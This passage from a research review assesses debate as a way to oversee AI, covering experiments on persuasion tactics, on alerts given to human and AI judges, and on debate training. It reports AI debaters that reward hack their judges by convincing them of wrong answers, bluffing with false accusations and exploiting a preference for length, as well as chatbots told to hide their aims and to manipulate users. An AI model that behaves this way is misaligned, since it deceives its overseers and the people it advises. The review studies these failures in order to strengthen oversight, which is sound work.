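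Cialdini and colleagues also used real advertisements from the 2018 Democratic primary for governor of Michigan, in which Shri Thanedar ran against Gretchen Whitmer. The 299 participants lived in other states, and each chose which candidate would receive a 10-cent donation. Without a response to Whitmer's advertisement, 90% chose her. Thanedar's real response advertisement reduced this to 75%. Two versions the researchers made by combining his accusations with her advertisement reduced it to 58% and 60%.

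The accusations in another experiment were easier to check. Before the 2020 Super Bowl, participants saw a commercial for the tax software TurboTax with text scrolling across it. According to the text, the company claimed to make filing taxes easy but had spent $10 million lobbying against free automatic filing. Other participants saw the same text over a different TurboTax commercial or on a black screen. The first commercial then aired during the game. A week later, 1,172 people who had watched the game completed a final survey. Those who had seen the text over the commercial that aired rated TurboTax 0.30 standard deviations lower than those who had seen it over the other commercial, and 0.24 lower than those who had seen it on a black screen.

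Better memory may not fully explain this result. The day after the game, 74% of people who had seen the text over the commercial that aired could identify the accusation, compared with 76% of those who had seen it on a black screen. Remembering an accusation may not be enough if people don't think of it while they watch the advertisement.

The method would probably work for a false accusation too. McKinley did not exist, so participants had no record to check his opponent's accusations against, and the accusations still influenced them for two weeks. Likewise, objections printed next to Alice's speech would remind the councilor of Bob's unfair complaints as well as his fair ones.

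### Does it matter who gives the alert?

Few experiments keep an alert's wording the same and vary only who gives it. None of these courtroom, campaign and advertising experiments compared an opponent with a neutral source. In Dolnik and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the prosecutor explained why defendants reveal damaging facts first, and no version had the judge explain it instead. So we don't know how much weaker an alert is when the person giving it has something to gain.

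The experiment on Trump's campaign comes fairly close, because it varied the party and race of the politician who called the appeal racist. A Republican has less to gain than a Democrat from criticizing the Republican candidate. But every accuser was a politician, and politicians may have other reasons to criticize a member of their own party.

Some evidence suggests that people discount an accusation when they think the accuser is too ready to make it. Tokeshi and Mendelberg cite a 2007 study by Nelson and colleagues about a white police officer who shot a Black man. White participants were more likely to see the shooting as racist when a white politician said so than when a Black politician did. Tokeshi and Mendelberg suggest that white voters may consider Black politicians too quick to call an action racist. In terms of Bayes' rule, this would mean the participants assumed a higher f for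 the Black politician. That assumption could have been wrong, and a judge could make the same mistake about Bob.

Tokeshi and Mendelberg's results fit the idea that people rely on a speaker's motives mainly when the speaker gives them nothing else to go on. The accusation of racism helped a white governor linked to a Black convict significantly more than it helped a Black governor linked to one. The effect of explaining the pardon differed less between the two governors, and that difference was not significant. But changing the governor's race also changed the photographs in the rival's advertisement, so the experiment did not vary the accuser alone.

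A proper test would show judges the same debate and the same alert, but tell different judges that it came from the rival, a neutral monitor or the organizers. Some alerts would have to be false, and judges would need to be able to check some but not others. If Bayes' rule is a good guide, the source should matter a lot for accusations about intent and very little for a claim such as the date of a flood. Researchers would need about 390 judges for each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two sources.

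### What an accusation costs the accuser

An accusation can damage the accuser's credibility, but doesn't always. Stanchi describes a mock trial by Rice and Leggett (1993), in which a young man had died when his car overturned on the way home from a party. His family sued the car's manufacturer. Some jurors heard the family's lawyer say in the opening statement that the defense would blame the man's drinking, and that his blood alcohol had been below the legal limit. Other jurors heard the lawyer give an opening statement that didn't mention drinking. All the jurors then heard the same defense statement.

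Jurors who heard the forewarning considered the family's lawyer more honest and effective, and the defense lawyer less honest. They were also more likely to discount the argument about drinking. But the family's lawyer gave them a fact about blood alcohol as well as a warning, and the other jurors never heard an answer to the defense. The experiment therefore cannot show that a warning alone would have helped the lawyer's reputation.

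Accusers can lose credibility when their audience checks what they say. James Stratman recorded the thoughts of court clerks as they read the briefs in a real appeal about environmental fines. One lawyer attributed to the lower court claims it had not clearly made and attacked them in a slightly sarcastic tone. The clerks reacted skeptically and came to favor the opposite conclusion. This was a single case, and Stanchi notes that clerks will defend a court more readily than they would defend an opposing lawyer.

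The accused can also answer with another alert. In 2008, Barack Obama suggested that John McCain's campaign wanted to frighten voters by pointing out that Obama didn't look like earlier presidents. McCain's campaign replied that Obama had "played the race card". Voters couldn't easily check either accusation about motives.

Organizers of AI debates could discourage false accusations by penalizing any accusation that fails the judge's check. In the earlier example, Bob accused Alice in 90% of the debates where she had done nothing wrong, and about one in nine of those accusations survived the check. Suppose a surviving accusation raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If a failed one has no penalty, each false accusation raises his chance by about 2 points on average, so he should keep making them. If a failed one lowers his chance by 5 points, each false accusation lowers it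 by about 2 points on average, so he should stop. His true accusations survive about 84% of the time, so even with the penalty each would raise his chance by about 16 points on average.

This would work only if the judge kept checking. A lawyer who makes false accusations may also lose the trust of a court that will hear their next case. An AI debater may face a different judge every time, so it may lack this incentive to be accurate unless the organizers keep a record of its failed accusations or penalize them in training.

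## Human judges of AI arguments

Penalties for false accusations would work only if human judges could tell which accusations are true. Experiments on AI arguments suggest that people often miss tactics, and that recognizing a tactic doesn't always stop it from working. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, which contained planted tactics but no alerts. Other recent experiments did alert people about an AI system, but mostly in conversations with a single chatbot.

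### Planted tactics in detective stories

Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The judges read only the debate.

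In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: anchoring, fallacies, jargon or verbosity. A debater using anchoring kept returning to facts it had stated at the start, so that the judge would interpret later evidence in light of them. A debater using fallacies relied on faulty reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones. Jargon meant using legal or forensic terms that added nothing, and verbosity meant using more words than the argument needed. Each story had one debate without a tactic and 16 with one (four tactics, two sides and two wordings), for 68 debates in all. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so they may have persuaded some judges fairly.

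Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested each version on six AI models. They kept a version only if the tactic moved at least one model's verdict toward the side using it and moved none away, and rewrote the versions that failed. The experiment therefore measured tactics that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Training would select tactics in a similar way, but jargon or padding that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect.

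Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the culprit. The tactics had an overall effect of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Under the forced-choice formula, making a case seem about 0.3 standard deviations stronger would produce this effect. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only about 75 people judged each tactic, and none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

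The tactics may not have helped both speakers equally. The first speaker won 67% of debates when it used a tactic and 50% when its opponent did, and the figure of 8.6 is half of that gap. In clean debates, the first speaker won 71%. Taken literally, these results mean that using a tactic did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's win rate by about 21 points. But only 72 people judged clean debates, so the first speaker's true win rate in them could plausibly be from 60% to 81%.

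Judges picked the right side in about 51% of the debates where neither side used a tactic, hardly better than guessing. They did no worse when one side used a tactic (52%), because the tactics helped the right side as often as the wrong one. In these debates, even an alert that removed a tactic's effect entirely would have left judges close to chance.

Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

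### Noticing a tactic and noticing a flaw

After giving a verdict, judges said whether they had noticed any biased debating, which side seemed more biased and what kind of bias it was. Of the 297 people who judged a debate with a tactic, 30% named the side using it and 11% named the tactic. Judges recognized verbosity most often, with 21% naming both the side and the tactic, compared with about 8% for each of the other tactics.

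Even the 30% figure may be an overestimate. It represents 88 people, all among the 164 who reported some bias. If all 164 had picked a side at random, about 82 would have been right. But some of them answered that both sides were equally biased or that they were unsure, so those who named a side probably did better than chance.

These 88 judges had chosen that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), which could mean that recognizing a tactic protects people from it. However, the other judges include both those who noticed no bias and those who noticed some but failed to name the right side. The published counts let us separate these two groups.

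| Judge's answer about bias | Judges | Chose the side with the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Named the side with the tactic | 88 | 48% |
| Reported bias but did not name that side | 76 | 80% |
| Reported no bias | 133 | 53% |

Judges who noticed nothing were only about six points more likely to choose the side with the tactic than judges who named it correctly. Most of the original 15-point gap comes from the middle group. This fits the suspicion that some judges picked a winner first and then called the loser biased. Judges who did this after voting for the side with the tactic would blame its opponent.

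Knowing about the tactics beforehand didn't seem to help judges resist them. Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate chose the side using it as often as judges who did not. Experience judging debates gave no clear protection either.

The judges wrote their explanations before anyone asked them about bias, so the explanations are better evidence of what they were thinking when they decided. Two researchers classified 242 of them. In debates with a tactic, judges whose explanations alluded to a bias chose the side using the tactic 8 times out of 13 (62%). Judges who alluded to neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning chose that side about as often, 104 times out of 162 (64%). Those who pointed out a flaw chose it 9 times out of 19 (47%).

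This is what we would expect if finding a flaw protects judges more than naming a tactic does, but the sample is very small. Only 9 of the 19 judges chose the side with the tactic, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 27% to 68%. If three more had chosen that side, the rate would have been 63%, almost the same as everyone else's.

The categories are also loose. One judge who mentioned bias was admitting to sympathy for a suspect who was reserved, like the judge. The researchers classified another judge's explanation as pointing out a flaw, although that judge had praised the verbose side as more persuasive and voted for it. Only eight judges in debates with a tactic based their verdict on an inconsistency in a story or testimony. Just two of them chose the side that used the tactic, but all eight were judging the easiest of the four mysteries.

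Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as marks in a carpet, were right 43 times out of 56, compared with 86 out of 186 for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges toward such evidence might help. But it might not make them resistant to tactics, since judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the side that used the tactic 31 times out of 45 (69%). The advantage also depended on the story. In the mystery about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the easiest mystery, judges who cited it did slightly worse than the rest.

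None of this tests an alert, because the opponent's speeches responded to the clean version of the debate. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of a tactic's gain when no rival answers it. A rival who could answer might eliminate the gain or make judges overcorrect. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to recognize a tactic, so the people who recognized one may have been more careful readers.

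### Debates that made people more accurate

Carro and colleagues ran debates about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again. The debates raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

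Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, but they became more confident. The contrast with debate is uncertain because the two groups ended only nine points apart, and with 80 to 90 people in each, that difference could easily be chance. The debate group had also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

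When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts into a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together afterwards added nothing. Voting can cancel out judges' independent mistakes, but not the effect of a tactic that sways most of them the same way.

In these debates, judges were more often right when they were confident. They were right 61% of the time overall after reading a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in the detective-story debates, judges who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. The planted tactics may have made judges more confident without making them more accurate, or the mysteries may have been harder.

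The gain in accuracy shows that debate can help people, although it did not help most of the AI judges in the same study. The gain is not evidence about naming tactics, because Carro and colleagues did not plant any tactics or vary whether the debaters gave alerts. Participants may have improved because they learned new facts, saw one debater refute the other, or saw both sides of the question. The debaters may sometimes have accused each other of using jargon or false authority, but nobody measured whether this helped.

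### Labels and warnings on AI messages

The simplest alert about an AI message is a label saying that an AI wrote it. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure their chatbot users know they are talking to an AI. Such a label names no tactic, and it appears to have almost no effect on persuasion.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7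 to 2.0), even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

The label also did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was. But Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so their experiment could not show whether a label helps people catch false claims.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* offers a likely reason these labels fail. In its experiment with a campaign chatbot, 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The disclosure of the chatbot's purpose roughly halved this effect, but it also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to hide its goal. Some people may therefore have reacted to the concealment rather than to the attempt at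 persuasion.

A more general warning worked about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two studies with 3,208 participants, some of whom read that AI systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. This warning reduced the chatbot's effect on their political opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue, in addition to this warning, made no detectable difference.

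The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell 0.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. People apparently resisted this conversation rather than rejecting AI altogether. Still, the chatbots argued about contested political questions, most of which have no correct answer, and usually argued against the participant's view. The paper leaves open whether such warnings make people more discerning or only harder to persuade.

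In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, alerting people with a warning and labels nearly doubled their average score for identifying which books the chatbot had promoted, from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also told some chatbots to hide their attempts at persuasion. These chatbots got only 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, and the identification score fell to 9.5%. Subtle persuasion was harder to spot but also less effective. Even if judges rarely believe a rival debater's alerts, the rival might still help by giving its opponent a reason to hide its tactics and so weaken them.

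*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that warning people about an AI assistant's bias did not reduce its effect on their opinions, whether the warning came before or after they used it. The 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while the assistant offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. Their opinions moved toward the assistant's position, and moved further than when they only read its suggestions as ordinary text. Putting the assistant's views into their own writing may have made the views seem like their own, much as people are harder to correct when they have thought of their own reasons for a false claim.

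Training may do more than a one-line warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)*, AI persuasion influenced people less after they played the part of a language model going through training. They viewed ethical recommendations more favorably and didn't simply reject what the AI recommended. They also reported knowing more about AI, but neither that nor their trust in AI explained why they had become harder to persuade.

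### Alerts that name a tactic during a conversation

Two experiments tested something closer to what a rival debater would do. In both, a separate monitor with no stake in the outcome named an AI system's tactics while people were still talking to the system.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI assistant for advice. The assistant had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants began to see tags under its manipulative messages. They could click a message to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

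Belief in the claim that the assistant was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among people without these alerts and by 3.3 points among people with them (d = 0.50). This is one of the largest effects of any alert about an AI system. Much of it is probably due to the alerts revealing what the assistant was trying to get people to believe as well as how it was doing so. People who saw the alerts also rated the assistant as less capable and less ethical. Every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show whether people would still have trusted an honest one.

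The alerts were also more reliable than a rival debater's could be. The assistant planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface based its alerts on that plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but found this unreliable. Two researchers who labeled 100 replies agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A rival debater that sees only its opponent's speeches would have the same problem. It might do better if the organizers let it read its opponent's internal activations, as the original debate proposal suggested.

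Participants who saw the alerts confronted the assistant about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, but disputed the content of its advice in 28%. Participants who disputed the content more frequently shifted less toward the assistant's aim (r = −0.13), while confronting its motives was not reliably correlated with the direction of the shift (r = −0.08). The two correlations are too similar to show that one response works better, and people who were already unconvinced may have argued more.

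Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window. When it detects a persuasion tactic, it barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the exchange. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use tactics such as flattery and favoring one brand. They followed 53.7% of the recommendations that came with a tactic when the dog was present, compared with 71.7% when it was absent.

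At least one of these decisions had a clearly worse option, a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Half of the people without the dog chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dog. For this choice, the alerts made people's decisions better and more independent of the chatbot.

Requiring people to write a reply to each alert seemed, if anything, to weaken the alert's effect. These participants followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. People taught about the tactics beforehand followed about 60%, which was also not significantly different from people who had no help. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either method.

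The dog's alerts worked without making people noticeably better at recognizing tactics. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a message that contained a planned tactic, and the alerts did not increase flagging. The shopping experiment found the reverse, since people there recognized more tactics but hardly changed their choices. To find out whether an alert protects judges, researchers will therefore have to measure verdicts, because asking judges what they noticed can overestimate or underestimate the protection.

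The dog also made mistakes. For each person, it detected about 8.7 of the 10 planned tactics and barked about four times at messages without one, so almost a third of its alerts were probably false. Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only recommendations that came with a tactic, so we don't know whether the false alerts led people to reject good advice. They warn that a monitor with the wrong incentives could use such alerts to steer people, and a rival debater has those incentives.

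### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether a rival's alert helps human judges by giving them different versions of the same debates. The clean debates should be ones that people judge well above chance, unlike the detective stories, so that a tactic can lower their accuracy and an alert can restore it. The table uses Alice's jargon about the footbridge as an example.

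| Version | Alice's speech | What the judge reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Plain wording | Bob's reply, with no alert |
| No alert | Jargon | Bob's reply, with no alert |
| Neutral alert | Jargon | Bob's reply and a note from the organizers naming the jargon |
| Rival's alert | Jargon | Bob's reply, in which he makes the same point as the note |
| False alert | Plain wording | Bob's reply, in which he calls an ordinary phrase jargon |
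| Refutation | Jargon | Bob's reply, in which he explains how little the phrase supports her case, without calling it jargon |

Alice should be right in half of the debates. Otherwise, judges who simply distrusted her more after an alert could look more or less accurate than they really were. Bob's replies should also be the same length in every version, so that an alert takes up words he could have used to argue, as it usually would.

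Comparing the neutral alert with the rival's alert would show how much less effective an alert is because Bob gains by giving it. The written explanations hinted that finding a flaw helps more than naming a tactic, and comparing the rival's alert with the refutation would test this. The clean debate would again serve as the baseline. Because researchers would assign the alerts at random, they wouldn't need to ask judges before the verdict what they had noticed, which might itself act as an alert. They could also ask for a second verdict some weeks later to check for a sleeper effect.

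If a tactic is worth 8.6 points and each person judges one debate, the experiment would need about 520 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an alert that removes the whole effect. It would need about 2,100 per version to have the same chance of detecting an alert that removes half of it. Fewer judges would be enough if each one scored Alice's case before and after the alert, or judged several debates.

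The false alert would be especially informative, since none of these experiments deliberately tested one. Suppose Alice wins 59% of debates with jargon and 50% without it. If Bob's true alert lowers her win rate to 50%, it seems to have neutralized the jargon. But if his false alert also lowers her win rate, from 50% to 41%, then the accusation reduces it by nine points whether or not it is true.

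## AI judges that are told to ignore persuasion

Training an AI system by debate takes far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge will usually be another AI system. In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues say they expect current models to supply the rewards for training the next generation. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too many for a person to read in time. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

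If a tactic wins over such a judge, the reward makes the debater more likely to use it again, so the weakness does more damage than one wrong verdict. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing the task well. Kenton and colleagues found signs that it carries over easily from one problem to another. Models that learned from verified answers earned much higher rewards on the problems they had practiced than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for models that learned from a judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge may make the same kind of error on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

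Developers can at least include a warning in an AI judge's instructions for every debate. The warning comes from a neutral source because the developers gain nothing from either debater's victory.

### Warnings in the judge's instructions

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems itself. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge then had to assess solutions from a model that was better at the task.

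The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether Alice's original final answer was correct. It was warned that Alice might cite results that do not exist, and was told to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. In debates with Bob, the judge was also told that he had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions.

These instructions did not protect the judge when Alice trained without an opponent. Her reward kept rising after her accuracy had peaked and started to fall, because she had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. As her solutions changed, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

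The experiment can't show whether the instruction to ignore persuasive language helped, because every version included it. The instruction may have delayed the reward hacking, or it may have done nothing. To find out, researchers would have to train Alice twice, once with the instruction and once without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post that better rules in the judge's instructions might solve some of the remaining problems.

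A warning may help less in training than in a single debate, because the warning stays the same while the debater changes. If the judge learns to ignore one kind of persuasive language, the debater has a reason to find another. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this.

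*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested instructions on AI judges outside training. It added persuasive language to incorrect mathematics solutions from six benchmarks. All 14 judges were notably susceptible and often gave these solutions higher scores. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. The language also worked when judges compared two solutions side by side. Certain prompts reduced its influence, but a substantial part remained. Similarly, warnings usually make people harder to persuade but not immune.

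*Judging the Judges* (2026), which evaluates ways of reducing bias in AI judges, found that the preference for longer answers varied between model families. An instruction that corrects this bias in one company's models may therefore fail on another's, or overcorrect a bias they hardly have.

A test can also make a warning look more effective than it is. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares two methods on seven biases. One alerts the judge to a particular bias before it evaluates the answers. The other gives the judge feedback about its bias, either from a separate model or from the judge itself, and has it evaluate the answers again. This resembles the comparison between early and late alerts in the human experiments. But in the tests for authority and formatting, only the wrong answers had the false authority or professional formatting, so a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting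 whichever answer used the tactic. In a real debate, the same policy would penalize Alice for using the tactic even when she was right.

Developers could add Guo and colleagues' reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false, and test it on debates in which both sides use the tactic equally often.

### What a trained critic added

The instructions alone had not helped, but adding Bob as an opponent raised Alice's peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded her for verified answers instead of the judge's approval, her peak accuracy was 77.3%. Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone on the judge's approval and training her on verified answers.

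The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after the peak. Alice's accuracy declined as training went on without Bob, but stayed near its highest level with him. On a task without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer in debate. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all verdicts are correct and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. It is calculated from correct and incorrect verdicts on both right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting or rejecting every answer. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

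The evidence comes from three training runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with verified answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Bob won mainly by pointing to steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified. In this report's terms, that is more refutation than naming a tactic. In one debate, Alice calculated her answer from what she took to be the smallest possible value of a sum. Bob replied that the sum could never reach this value, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge worked through the equation, agreed with Bob and correctly rejected Alice's answer.

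Bob also made objections that did not matter, such as complaints about ambiguities in the wording of a problem. These objections sometimes won him one or more of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. In another debate, he accused Alice of handling a special case inconsistently, although her solution was correct. The judge checked the case for itself and ruled in her favor.

The instructions to Bob had even less lasting effect than those to the judge. By default, they described him as an honest broker who should confirm Alice's solution if he found no important flaw. Early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. A version of Bob instructed to present the strongest case against Alice ended up behaving the same way. By then, the judge could infer almost nothing from the mere fact that Bob objected.

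Bob probably helped because he learned alongside Alice. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn during training produced results no better than Alice alone. When the judge was instead shown two of Alice's solutions and asked to pick the better one, she learned to exploit it faster than a judge that saw a single solution.

### Bluffs and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge. They turned off the private reasoning it had used before answering and limited its visible response to under 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Bob behaved much worse, relying mostly on bluffs, accusing Alice of mistakes she had not made, and the judge was easily swayed.

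The standard instructions warned the judge that Bob would look for flaws in correct solutions. The weakened judge presumably received this warning too, since the prompts for models without private reasoning differ only in their final instructions, according to the paper's appendix. It still believed Bob's false accusations, while the stronger judge, given the same warning, usually rejected them. The judges differed in their ability to check an accusation, and a warning cannot provide that ability.

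The weakened judge's verdicts stayed closest to the truth when Alice could rebut Bob, strayed further when Bob had the last word, and strayed furthest without Bob. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched her accuracy under the stronger judge without a rebuttal. The extra turn didn't help the stronger judge, apparently because its verdicts had already stayed close to the truth.

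In the rebuttals, Alice used emphatic formatting and accusatory language about Bob, so both sides were now naming each other's faults. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. In one example, Bob told the judge to look carefully at a step involving calculus, without saying what was wrong with it. Alice explained the step again and called his criticism baseless, and the judge correctly ruled for her. Because her reply did both, it is unclear whether the explanation or the accusation persuaded the judge.

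The three-turn debates also differed in their instructions, which added a warning that Alice would defend her solution even if it was wrong and told the judge to ignore who had spoken last. Some of the improvement could therefore come from these new instructions instead of the rebuttal in the extra turn. The rebuttal is the more likely cause because the warning about Bob had achieved so little, but Kenton and colleagues did not test the two separately.

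Their post compares Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who should make the best case he can whether or not it is true. On this view, debate can still work when Bob lies, as long as his accusations push Alice toward better answers. But Kenton and colleagues admit that his speeches fell short of this ideal too. He found real mistakes, but he also made many superficial attempts to sway the judge.

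Bob's false accusations can make Alice lose more often without weakening her incentive in training to find the correct answer. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, so being right raises her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If the accusations lower both rates by 30 points, to 60% and 30%, being right still raises her chance by 30 points. If they are more effective against right answers and lower the rates to 40% and 30%, being right raises her chance by only 10 points.

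This may explain a puzzling result. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge about whether Alice was right. Training did not correct this, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who likewise trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this reward hacking grew worse during training, but the solutions still became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could largely solve before training began. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it must either concede or invent some, and rewarding it for winning encourages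 it to invent them.

The biggest danger in Kenton and colleagues' own experiments was a Bob with no word limit, who exploited the judge's preference for length until Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training with current models will by default teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, Bob has an advantage because he can read Alice's solution before choosing his attack, while she has to write one that will withstand whatever he says. With the highest limit, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held up.

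The same model plays both parts, so this training also rewards it for making accusations it cannot support. Kenton and colleagues measured only whether Alice's final answers were right. They did not test whether debate training affects a model's tendency to deceive, which they leave to later work.

### When a weak judge can use a critic

A critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones and still fail to convey this to the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob, the critic, in two ways, while keeping Alice, who wrote the solutions, fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

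Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and did not train the models. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. In some versions, a critic played by the same model could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

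| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

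The critic helped three of the five judges. Those three accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, which few of the experiments on warnings have shown.

In all three pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. The two conditions were either both present or both absent, so these five pairs cannot show which matters more. The first gain in the table also shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge working alone did better with them. The wording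 of a judge's instructions can evidently matter even when it contains no warning about persuasion.

Telling a judge like gpt-oss-20B to verify the critic's objection might be more useful than telling it to distrust the critic, because distrust alone would make it ignore good objections along with bad ones. But the judge would gain little by checking unless the critic were better at spotting errors than the judge.

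Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments. Among the pairs where the critic helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with the benefit Kenton and colleagues found for their weakened judge. A likely reason is that training had taught their Bob to bluff, so Alice had false accusations to answer. The untrained critics in these experiments seldom invented flaws and mostly erred by approving bad answers. They could also agree with the proposer, which made them more like a neutral monitor than a rival.

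### What an AI judge already believes

In Carro and colleagues' study, the debates that made people more accurate had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows how often six of the models chose the correct statement before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
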